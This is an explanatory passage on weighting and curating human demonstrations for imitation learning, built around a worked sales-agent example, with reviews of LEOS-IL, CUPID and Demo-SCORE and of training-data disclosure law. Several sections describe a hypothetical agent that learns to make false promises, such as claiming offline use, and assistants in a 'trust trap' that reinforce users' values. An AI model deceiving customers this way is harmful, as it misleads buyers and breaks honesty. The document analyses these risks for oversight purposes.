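LEOS-IL trains a classifier to guess which demonstrator produced each action. This needs no grades, because the company already knows who made each recording. The guess still helps estimate quality, since good actions come more often from more expert demonstrators. Lu, Lei and colleagues (2021) devised this indirect method for sorting unlabelled examples in *Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets via Surrogate Set Classification*, for use when someone supplies the proportions in each group. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) adapted it to use estimated proportions.

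The next step connects the guess to quality. Let x be an action's quality score, the probability that it is good. If everyone recorded the same number of actions, the chance that person i produced this one is proportional to

αᵢx + (1 − αᵢ)(1 − x)

The network outputs x, and the formula uses x to predict who acted. Training adjusts the network until these predictions match the recordings as closely as possible.

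The formula needs the expertise levels, which are also unknown. LEOS-IL starts with random values between 0.1 and 0.9 and then alternates between two updates. It trains the quality scores with the expertise levels held fixed, then sets each person's expertise level to the share of their actions that score above one half. If everyone ends up with nearly the same level, it starts again from new random values.

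### Two salespeople, two explanations

Suppose salespeople A and B have each answered the question about offline use 100 times. A said "no" 80 times and "yes" 20 times, and B did the reverse. The correct answer is "no", but the algorithm can't check the product.

If the random starting values are 0.7 for A and 0.4 for B, the formula can predict at most a 64% chance (0.7/1.1) that a reply came from A, which happens when the reply's score x is 1. In the recordings, 80% of the "no" replies come from A, so training pushes their score up to 1. Only 20% of the "yes" replies come from A, so training pushes their score down to 0 for the same reason. The second update then counts the replies that score above one half, which gives A an expertise level of 0.8 and B one of 0.2. With these levels the formula matches the recordings exactly, so the scores and levels stop changing.

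Now swap the starting values, so that A begins at 0.4 and B at 0.7. A "no" still points to A, but A now counts as the weaker seller, so "no" gets a score of 0. The estimates settle at 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, and again they match the recordings exactly:

| | A is 80% good, B is 20% good | A is 20% good, B is 80% good |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score of "no" | 1 | 0 |
| Quality score of "yes" | 0 | 1 |
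| Predicted share of "no" replies that come from A | 80% | 80% |
| Predicted share of "yes" replies that come from A | 20% | 20% |

More calls would not help tell the two explanations apart. Replacing every αᵢ with 1 − αᵢ and every x with 1 − x leaves the formula unchanged, so both explanations always fit equally well. In this example, whichever salesperson happens to get the higher starting value ends up rated as the good one.

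The recordings also fit an explanation in which the two patterns overlap, with "no" appearing 90% of the time in the good pattern and 10% of the time in the poor one. A's expertise level would then be 0.875 and B's 0.125. Pan and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that some actions occur only in good behaviour and others only in poor behaviour. That assumption doesn't rule out the reversal, because it doesn't determine which pattern is the good one.

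### How much a few expert answers decide

To find out whether the estimates are reversed, Pan and colleagues ask an expert to check the labels of five actions. If most of the answers contradict the labels, the program reverses every quality score and expertise level. One question worked about as well as five in their tests because the two groups of actions were almost perfectly separated.

These few answers have a disproportionate influence on what the agent learns. Suppose the sales agent learns only from high-scoring replies. If the expert gets the direction right, A has 80% of the weight and the agent learns to say "no". If the expert gets it wrong, B has 80% of the weight and the agent learns to promise offline use every time. The same few answers would determine which behavior the agent learns even if the data covered 100 salespeople and thousands of calls.

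That makes the expert's answers a practical point of oversight. Nobody can review every quality score, but a reviewer can easily check who answered five questions, which replies they saw and what they understood by "good". A sales manager who took it to mean "likely to close the deal" might approve of the false "yes". (The next section discusses who should give these answers.)

Asking an expert more questions reduces the effect of careless answers. If the expert misjudges each action 20% of the time, independently, relying on one question reverses the scores 20% of the time, while using the majority answer from five questions reverses them about 6% of the time. More questions don't correct errors caused by a mistaken belief, such as thinking that the product works offline.

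The individual answers are also worth checking. If three agree with the labels and two don't, the algorithm may have separated the calls by something other than quality, such as whether their style is chatty or brief. The majority rule would still classify one style as good.

### Refinement by practice

LEOS-IL then lets the agent practise and rewards it for actions with high quality scores. A sales agent would need simulated customers for this. Meanwhile, the program keeps training the scoring network, using the agent's early attempts as examples of poor behaviour. It also repeatedly selects the highest-scoring fraction of the recorded actions as its set of good ones. Once that set stops changing much, the program freezes it, because by then the agent acts well and its attempts are no longer useful examples of poor behaviour. Without the freeze, a simulated four-legged walker's score fell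 from 6,085 to 2,130.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on simulated bodies that walk, run or swim. Each test had six demonstrators with 5,000 actions each. When their true expertise levels ran from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimates were off by less than 0.004 on average. When the levels ran only from 0.05 to 0.15, LEOS-IL put the demonstrators in the right order but overestimated all of them:

| Demonstrator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
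|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True expertise level | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Estimate, swimmer | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Estimate, four-legged walker | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Estimate, two-legged walker | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Weights based on such estimates would be too equal. The best demonstrator was three times as expert as the worst, but the estimated ratio for the two-legged walker was only 1.6.

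Practice corrected many of these errors. In the low range, 43% to 79% of the actions that LEOS-IL labelled good were good before practice, compared with 88% to almost 100% afterwards. On the four-legged walker, LEOS-IL scored 6,085 in the wide range and 5,932 in the low range, while ILEED and behaviour cloning both scored below 1,500. The fully trained program that supplied the good actions scored 6,766.

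One reason to expect worse results on real data is that Pan and colleagues built their demonstrators by mixing actions from the fully trained program with actions from an early version of it. The data therefore had exactly the structure the algorithm assumes, in which all demonstrators share one good pattern of behavior and one poor one.

They also set the fraction of recordings that the program treats as good to the true share, which was 10% in the low range. A company wouldn't know that figure. With 15%, the four-legged walker's score fell to 3,663, and with 20% it fell to 1,757. The method's own first estimates for this walker average about 20%, so a company that relied on them could have lost nearly all of the benefit.

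### Judging recordings by their results

Three other methods, all for robots, score each recording by its effect on the agent that learns from it. They can give two recordings by the same person very different scores.

In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) describe Demo-SCORE, a method for choosing which human demonstrations a robot should learn from. They first train the robot on all the demonstrations, let it attempt the task at several stages of training, and record which attempts succeed. They then train a small classifier to predict, from the robot's position at any moment, whether an attempt will succeed, and use it to discard the human demonstrations that look like the robot's failures. Every human demonstration in these experiments had succeeded, but some used techniques that the robot couldn't reproduce reliably, such as picking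 up a spoon by the edge of its bowl.

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) also begins with test attempts. For each action in an attempt, it estimates how much each demonstration contributed to making that action likely. It adds these contributions for successful attempts and subtracts them for failed ones. Each demonstration's total estimates how the success rate would change if training gave that demonstration slightly more weight. This is close to a direct measurement of what a demonstrator's weight should reflect, but it takes about as much computation as training the robot.

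Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, start from a small set of recordings of desirable behaviour, usually ten. Training on a recording moves the agent's parameters in some direction, and their method compares that direction with the one that would improve the agent's predictions of the chosen examples. It scores each action by its closest match among the examples, averages the scores over each recording, and keeps the recordings with the highest averages. Choosing the examples is an outside judgement, much like answering the expert questions in LEOS-IL.

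| Method | Outside judgement it needs | Test | Success rate without it | Success rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo-SCORE | Which of the robot's attempts succeeded | Simulated arm putting a square nut on a peg | 79.9% (all data) | 94.4% |
| CUPID | Which of the robot's attempts succeeded | Real arm taking a book from a shelf | 44% (all data) | 84% |
| Quality over Quantity | A few examples of desirable behaviour | Simulated arm putting a can in a bin | 76.0% (best rival method) | 99.2% |

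The rows aren't comparable because the tasks and data differ. Half of the recordings in the can test were failed attempts, which are easier to filter out than successful recordings by mediocre operators. The two percentages in the shelf test are each based on only 25 attempts and correspond to 11 and 21 successes.

Comparisons by other researchers have been less favourable. *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several selection methods with random selection and with no selection, using successful recordings by operators of three skill levels. None of the selections was significantly better than training on everything. On the nut task, training on all 300 recordings gave a success rate of 79.7%. The researchers' version of CUPID dropped a quarter of the recordings and reached 82.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. They also ran CUPID's scoring step three times, and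 the rankings correlated only weakly, at 0.16 to 0.31. A demonstrator's weight could therefore depend heavily on which run the company used.

Agia and colleagues had already found that removing almost any recording hurt performance on the nut task, whereas about 15% of the data was enough for a simpler lifting task. How much a company gains from selecting data depends on how much redundant or harmful data it has.

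Quality over Quantity also lost its advantage in a harder setting. *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (Jeong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used it to find helpful recordings among demonstrations of other tasks. In five comparisons, robots trained on its selections did between 1.1 percentage points worse and 2.8 points better than robots trained on a random selection. Jeong and colleagues were comparing it with their own method, so they had little incentive to make it perform well.

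Some of the optimism in this field comes from how researchers check their scores. Bedi (2026), in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, points out that they typically test whether a score detects recordings already labelled as bad, rather than whether the resulting agent performs better. Results also depend on how the agent is tested. Xu and colleagues first found that keeping the shortest three quarters of the recordings raised success from 76.7% to 86.7%. That figure came from the best of several training checkpoints. When they tested the same robots at the final checkpoint, with more attempts, success was 80.5% without selection and 79.5% with it.

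### Where skill estimates go wrong

An expertise level is a single number, but people are often good at one part of a job and bad at another. Suppose A and B each answer equal numbers of pricing and technical questions:

| | A answers correctly | B answers correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing questions | 90% | 50% |
| Technical questions | 30% | 60% |

A is right 60% of the time overall and B 55%. If LEOS-IL starts with a higher value for A, it will treat whatever is typical of A as good, including both correct pricing answers and wrong technical answers. The updates settle on high scores for both kinds of answer, with expertise levels of 80% for A and 45% for B. Reversing the scores and expertise levels gives A 20% and B 55%, but correct pricing answers then count as poor. An expert who saw only pricing questions would confirm the first result, and the agent would learn A's technical mistakes.

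The company could run the method separately for each topic and ask the expert about each, but it would then have less data for each estimate. One version of ILEED lets skill vary with the situation. In a test with three simulated demonstrators, each competent at a different task and almost random at the other two, it scored 0.70, while the best demonstrator scored 0.44. When all three were fully competent, it scored 0.89 and they scored 0.94. Finer grading doesn't always help, though. Bedi's *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (2026) tested scoring each phase of a robot task with the measure that suited it best. This was the worst of three strategies on two of three tasks, because scores from phases without any defect diluted the useful signal.

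LEOS-IL can separate out a common fault as long as some people have it more than others. But if all 100 salespeople overstate in 20% of their calls, an overstatement gives no clue to who made it, so the method can't separate out the fault. A company-wide script containing a false claim would produce this situation.

Estimates of skill can also penalise methods that are good but rare. Agia and colleagues had a robot tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place, and the rest picked it up and moved it. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked. A robot trained on all the data slid the bin every time and always failed. Two scoring methods that reward consistency gave low scores to the pick-and-place recordings because they were more varied, and the robots trained on their selections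 kept sliding the bin. Demo-SCORE could not run because it needs some successes to learn from. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and robots trained on its selections succeeded 84% to 88% of the time.

CUPID could do this only because the test included the altered bin. In sales, the rare method might be to say "I'll check with an engineer and call you back". If the test calls contain no question that a salesperson is likely to get wrong, this method will look like a waste of time.

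Favouring variety is a risky remedy. *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026) found that selecting for variety generally beat random removal but fell short of most methods that use information about quality or results. Xu and colleagues adapted a different measure of variety for the nut task and kept a quarter of the recordings. Because unskilled people do things in many different ways, the selection contained 51 recordings by the least skilled operators and two by the most skilled. The success rate was 41.7%, compared with 62.5% for a random quarter.

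Even a perfect estimate of demonstrators' skill could miss misconduct. If success means a closed sale and false promises help close sales, CUPID will credit the calls that taught the agent to make such promises, and Demo-SCORE will discard honest calls that resemble lost deals. If salespeople differ most clearly in how well they know the product, LEOS-IL's two patterns will be knowledgeable and ignorant replies. The expert can say which pattern is better, but that will not separate knowledgeable salespeople who are honest from those who are not.

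CUPID and Demo-SCORE could account for conduct if the company changed what counts as success. Reviewers could listen to the agent's test calls and mark a sale as a failure whenever the agent made a false promise. CUPID would then subtract credit from the recordings that encouraged the promise, including recordings that nobody had reviewed. The robot experiments needed only 25 to 100 attempts per task. Sales calls would probably need many more, since whether a customer buys depends on many things besides what the agent says.

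## Overseeing the choice of demonstrators

Even when an algorithm estimates skill, someone still has to define good work. A company should do this before it selects any recordings, and document the decision well enough for an outside reviewer to check it. The process has seven steps: stating whose behaviour is wanted, judging competence and conduct separately, recording who supplied what, computing the weights, comparing weight with conduct, training with and without suspect groups, and repeating the checks once the agent starts learning from users.

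### Before training

The company begins by writing down whose behaviour it wants the agent to learn, and why. The statement should be specific enough for someone to disagree with it. "We used our best sellers" is too vague. "We gave extra weight to the 20 people who closed the most deals last year, because they explain the product well" is much better, partly because a reviewer can see that the company chose these people by deals closed, and can ask why it didn't measure how well they explain. The statement should also name the conduct that the company doesn't want. It should be dated so that nobody can fit the reasons to the results afterwards.

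Next, the company judges each person's competence and conduct separately. If it averages the two scores, a seller with 9 out of 10 for competence and 3 for conduct gets a 6, the same as someone with a 6 for both. Where possible, different people should judge competence and conduct. Whoever reviews conduct shouldn't see the sales figures, since a large sale at the end of a call makes a doubtful promise easier to excuse.

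The company then records who supplied what. Each recording needs a code for the person who made it, and the code has to stay attached when engineers cut, filter or rewrite the text. People who rate the agent's replies need codes too, and so do any AI models that generated training examples. The company should also list the recordings it rejected and why, because the people who made them may have had no influence on the agent.

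### Weights and conduct

With those records, the company can compute each person's share of the training text, counting repetitions, and each rater's share of the comparisons. It should repeat the calculation for the situations that matter most.

A long table of weights is hard to read, so it helps to add a single measure of concentration, the *effective number* of demonstrators. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. With equal weights, 100 salespeople have an effective number of 100. If each of the 20 top sellers counts five times as much as anyone else, it falls to 56. One person took 300 of the 400 calls about offline use, so the effective number for that question is less than two, and the agent is close to a copy of that person when it answers.

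The company also has to find out whether salespeople with more weight in training tend to behave worse. To do this without judging everyone, a reviewer draws 200 relevant remarks in the proportions that the training program uses, then another 200 giving every salesperson an equal chance of selection, and counts the overstatements in each sample. In the sales case, the expected rates are 38% and 20%. The standard error of the difference is about 4.4 percentage points, so the reviewer would very likely detect a true gap of 18 points. If the two rates are similar, weighting is probably not making overstatement much worse, though the agent may still learn to overstate from the salespeople as a whole.

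### Training with and without a group

Comparing samples shows what is in the data, but to find out how a group of demonstrators affects the agent, the company has to train a second agent without that group's demonstrations.

Suppose the company suspects the 12 top sellers who overstate. They account for 60 of the 180 units of training weight, and without them the predicted rate of overstating is 8/120, or 7%. The company should also train a control agent with a random third of the training weight removed, because having less data can itself change an agent. Training also involves chance, so each version needs several runs. If the agent trained without the suspects still overstates 30% of the time, the cause is probably the raters or the model's earlier training.

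Retraining takes a lot of compute. The CUPID method of Agia and colleagues avoids it by extrapolating from the effect of a very small change in weight, which works best when the real change is also small. In the sales model, a straight-line extrapolation predicts that removing the 12 suspects would reduce overstating to 17%, but the true figure is 7%. A sensible compromise is to use extrapolation to decide which groups to suspect, and retraining to confirm the suspicion.

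Removing demonstrators also removes whatever else they taught the agent, so the company should compare the agents on overstating, other kinds of misconduct, and product knowledge.

### When the agent learns from users

All these checks go out of date if the agent keeps learning after release. Anthropic's *model training notice* lists, among its data sources, conversations that users submit as feedback and conversations from users who have opted in to training. These users become demonstrators or raters without anyone selecting them, and those who write the most have the most weight.

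The original audit becomes outdated quickly. If user conversations replace a random tenth of the training set each month, the audited calls make up only 28% of the set after a year. Each time it retrains, the company should sample the new data, recompute the weights and rerun its tests, including the label-swap test.

User satisfaction is a poor substitute for these checks. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values and pulls the user towards that estimate. People rely on an assistant more when its estimate is close to what they currently value, whether or not those values suit their circumstances. This can lead to a "trust trap", in which user and assistant continue to agree on values that no longer suit the world around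 them.

This is a mathematical model, and it assumes the pull that creates the trap. But a sales agent could plausibly get into a similar position with its regular customers, who might come to expect big promises and rate the agent highly for making them. So at least some conduct reviewers should be people who don't use the agent.

### Two controls on the sales agent

If the checks show that people with more weight are more likely to overstate, the company can change the weights or change which people it includes. Suppose it considers two measures. A cap would limit a top seller to twice the weight of anyone else. A conduct review would remove 70% of the people who overstate and, by mistake, 5% of those who don't.

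Without either control, the people who overstate hold 68 of the 180 units of weight, or 38%. The cap reduces their share to 27%, or 32 units (12 × 2 + 8) out of 120 (20 × 2 + 80).

On average, the review leaves 3.6 of the 12 top sellers who overstate and 7.6 of the 8 who don't. Among the others, it leaves 2.4 of the 8 who overstate and 68.4 of the 72 who don't. Top sellers still count five times as much, so those who overstate have a weight of 3.6 × 5 + 2.4 = 20.4 out of a total of 11.2 × 5 + 70.8 = 126.8, or 16%. With the cap added, their weight is 9.6 out of 93.2, or 10%.

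To estimate the cost in skill, suppose that top sellers can settle 80% of customers' technical questions on the first call and other sellers 60%, and that within each group the people who overstate are as skilled as the rest. If the agent's skill is the weighted average of its demonstrators', then:

| Control | Predicted overstating | Top sellers' share of the weight | Technical questions settled |
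|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 56% | 71% |
| Cap at twice the ordinary weight | 27% | 33% | 67% |
| Conduct review | 16% | 44% | 69% |
| Both | 10% | 24% | 65% |

On these assumptions, the review prevents more overstating than the cap and loses less skill, because it removes people for their conduct, while the cap reduces the influence of honest and dishonest top sellers alike. A review would need to catch only about 43% of the people who overstate to match the cap.

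After the review, the company can also recover the lost skill by raising the weight of the remaining top sellers to 7.9 times the ordinary weight, which restores their 56% share. The agent would again settle 71% of technical questions and would overstate 19% of the time, half the original rate. But about 11 people would carry more than half of the weight, so one mistake by the reviewers would have a large effect.

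The cap is still useful because it doesn't depend on the reviewers. Suppose they are reluctant to fail their most admired colleagues and catch only 40% of the top sellers who overstate. The review alone then lowers the rate only to 27%, while the review and cap together lower it to 17%. An engineer can also apply the cap in an afternoon, whereas a review takes many hours of listening.

A catch rate of 70% is realistic only if someone puts in those hours. Suppose reviewers recognise an overstatement one time in three, because many are subtle, and wrongly mark 1.7% of accurate remarks as overstated. If they check three relevant calls per person, or 300 in total, and remove anyone with a marked remark, they catch 70% of the people who overstate and wrongly remove 5% of the rest. With six calls per person, they catch 91% and wrongly remove 10%, and predicted overstating falls to about 6% even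 without a cap. These figures assume that the reviewers' errors are independent.

Removing a person from the training data also removes their product knowledge. The company could instead delete only the overstated remarks, which would keep most of that knowledge. But a pushy style could survive in the remaining remarks, and overstating may come back with it. Training one agent each way and comparing them is the only reliable way to find out which effect is larger.

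### Who should decide what good conduct is

The arithmetic depends on everyone agreeing about what counts as overstating. Some cases are easy, such as a claim that the product works offline, which is either true or false. But somebody has to decide whether "Most customers love it" is a harmless figure of speech or a claim that needs evidence.

One answer is to let the agent learn from the community it serves. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, argue that an AI should learn local values by watching people, as a child does, since no single moral code fits every culture. They tested the idea with 300 adults in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each participant played a timed cooking game next to another cook who had to walk further to fetch onions. Participants could pass an onion across, but doing so took time away from making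 their own soup. They didn't know that the other cook was a program.

In the first round, Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants gave away 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues then trained an agent on each group's moves using *inverse reinforcement learning*, which estimates what people value from their actions instead of copying those actions directly. The agent trained on Latino players put a higher value on sharing, and still did in six new kitchen layouts.

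The researchers also applied the learned values to a different problem, in which an agent with a regular income decides at each step whether to give money to a poorer one. The agent trained on Latino players again gave more often. However, a person had to tell the system that money in the new problem corresponded to onions in the old one, and nobody checked whether the human participants would have donated in the same pattern.

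The experiment shows that an agent can learn a group's average behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the behaviour was cultural. The spread within each group (standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21) was much larger than the gap of 0.10 between them. The groups also differed in gender balance. Women made up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino participants, and the researchers report that gender and political leaning also influenced how people played. Participants lost points when they shared, but no money.

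A more basic difficulty with the proposal, which Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge, is that an agent that learns from a community will also learn the prejudices common in it. They suggest filtering what the agent sees and does, but someone then has to decide what the filter blocks. It also matters which community the agent learns from. On the sales floor, an agent that learned from the salespeople would learn that promising too much is normal for a fifth of them, while one that learned from customers might learn a stricter standard.

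The community's behavior may also change. In the cooking game, participants whom the program had helped in the second round gave away about twice as many onions in the third, while those it hadn't helped gave away about as many as before. Users who spend time with an agent may come to behave as it does, and the agent would then be learning from behavior it had influenced.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, would train AI towards what people aspire to rather than how they actually behave. They argue that people say they want AI to be accurate and honest, but reward agreement and reassurance when rating individual answers. In their scheme, the AI aims to be as competent as possible within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. No amount of success justifies breaking these limits, so an agent that closed twice as many deals by falsely promising offline use would have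 failed.

They leave a good deal open beyond this minimum. The agent should adapt its language and manners to local custom, and it can follow the people it serves on questions where reasonable people differ, such as how direct to be. They also allow a model to write a persuasive sales pitch, but not to invent a testimonial.

Their evidence that common values are often bad is uneven. They cite surveys in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say that getting a job through connections is common. But people can disapprove of a practice they think is common. A better example is their finding that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon say taking a bribe at work is never justifiable.

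Kazeev and Phan concede that users would drop an assistant that scolded them for wanting a sales pitch, so they accept a standard of integrity that is higher than the surrounding society's but not absolute. The agent's strictness then depends partly on what its users will tolerate, a dependence Kazeev and Phan set out to avoid.

A company could also keep disagreement visible by choosing a panel openly and recording each group's verdict separately. Kazeev and Phan note that ordinary training on human ratings mostly treats disagreement as noise and averages it away. Suppose that salespeople all accept the line "Most customers love it", customers all reject it, and consumer lawyers are evenly split. A pool of eight salespeople, two customers and two lawyers approves the line by nine votes to three. With four people from each group, the same opinions produce a six-to-six tie, so the result depends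 on the panel's composition.

An ordinary pool of raters has a composition too, and usually nobody chose it for a reason, so this objection doesn't apply only to panels. Separate verdicts also give the company more options. It could forbid any line that customers reject, or have the agent use the line only when it can add a figure. But a panel can't settle a factual question, such as whether the product works offline, even if eleven of its twelve members agree.

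For the sales agent, it is probably best to divide the judging among different groups. Engineers and product records should determine what is true, and no vote should override them. Customers should have a large say in what counts as misleading, because misleading claims harm them. Sales managers know most about sales skill and should judge that, but they shouldn't judge conduct if their pay depends on sales.

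### Whether curators only add their own biases

A critic could fairly say that this replaces the biases of 100 salespeople with those of a few curators. The salespeople's quirks differ and partly cancel out, but a single reviewer's quirks affect every decision. Web filters that favoured newspapers from wealthier schools had this problem, although their designers only wanted to select good writing.

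The sales review could go wrong in the same way. It wrongly removes 5% of the 80 people who don't overstate, which is four people. If the four are scattered across the company, little is lost. But if the reviewers mistake a regional way of speaking for pushiness, all four may come from the same regional office of eight, which then loses half its demonstrators. The overall error rate is 5% in both cases, so the company has to look at who was wrongly removed.

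Leaving the data alone wouldn't solve this, because the recordings already reflect choices about which offices to record and whose calls to keep. Kazeev and Phan similarly argue that an AI that follows "aggregate preference" really follows the preferences of whichever raters the annotation budget happened to pay for. They also argue that written principles are easier to contest than the unwritten norms in a mass of ratings.

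They give a more useful practical answer to the charge that their own floor is culturally loaded. They accept that their defence of it comes from a particular tradition, but say that accuracy differs from a taste because it can be checked against something other than people's opinions. Anyone with the product and no internet connection can correct a reviewer who wrongly marks "it works offline" as true, but no similar test can refute a reviewer's dislike of a regional accent.

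So the objection is stronger when curators judge tone or decide what to check than when they check facts. Kazeev and Phan themselves treat choosing which outcome to measure as a value judgement when people disagree about the goal. Curators who checked every technical claim but no claims about price would make no factual errors and still produce a skewed agent.

To measure how much its curators matter, a company can have a second team with a different background review the same calls without seeing the first team's decisions. If the teams remove largely different people, the removals reflect the reviewers more than the salespeople. The company can also train one agent on each team's selection and compare the agents. Neither comparison will reveal a bias that both teams share, which is a good reason to recruit the second team from outside the company.

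### What developers have to disclose

An outside reviewer can do very little of this without knowing the weights. The European Union and California now require developers to publish information about training data, but not the weights.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires providers to name large public datasets and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took. Small companies can list fewer domains. Providers must also say whether they trained on user data or AI-generated text. Fines can reach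 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The notice states that providers don't have to disclose the exact mix of their sources. They report the total amount of text as one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Anthropic reports the top range for Claude Opus 5. The list of domains doesn't show each website's share of the data or whether the developer repeated its pages. Providers need only describe in words the examples that hired people wrote or labelled, although those people may have more influence per word than anyone else.

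Early compliance was poor. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively and found five summaries published by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider.

California's law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* gives the current text, which lists 12 topics. Developers must name the sources or owners of their datasets, say whether and why they cleaned or modified the data, and give at least a general range for the number of data points. The list doesn't include any person's or group's share of the data. An earlier draft would have required a description of each dataset. According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, legislators replaced this with a "high-level summary" because a developer's selection of datasets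 might be a trade secret.

AB 2013 covers more downstream companies than the EU rule. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the California law also applies to companies that substantially modify a system for public use, including by fine-tuning. A company whose sales agent talks to Californian customers might therefore have to publish a summary. The EU template excludes customer data used to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose, and a company that modifies a model enough to become a provider itself has to report only the data it added.

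The published summaries tend to give little detail. Popular AI reports that OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad classes, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Willison (2026) found almost nothing of interest in the documentation for Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab. AB 2013 itself sets no penalties, though the state could probably enforce it through its unfair competition law.

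xAI is challenging even this limited disclosure requirement, arguing that AB 2013 violates free speech and that even a partial account of its sources could help its rivals. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law, finding that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force.

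Even if California wins, companies would not have to disclose the weights. Two companies could each train a sales agent on the same recordings of the same 100 salespeople, with one weighting everyone equally and the other counting each top seller 100 times as much as each of the rest. The expected rate of overstating is 20% for the first agent and 58% for the second. Yet both companies could publish the same summary and comply with either law. Adding a sentence such as "Our top sellers are 20% of the people and 96% of the training weight" would distinguish the two companies.

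Companies may have fair reasons to keep such figures from competitors, but those reasons don't apply to a reviewer who has agreed to keep the figures confidential. A business that buys an agent can make access to them a condition of the contract. It should ask for the table of weights by group, the results of the conduct review, and the comparison between agents trained with and without the suspect groups.
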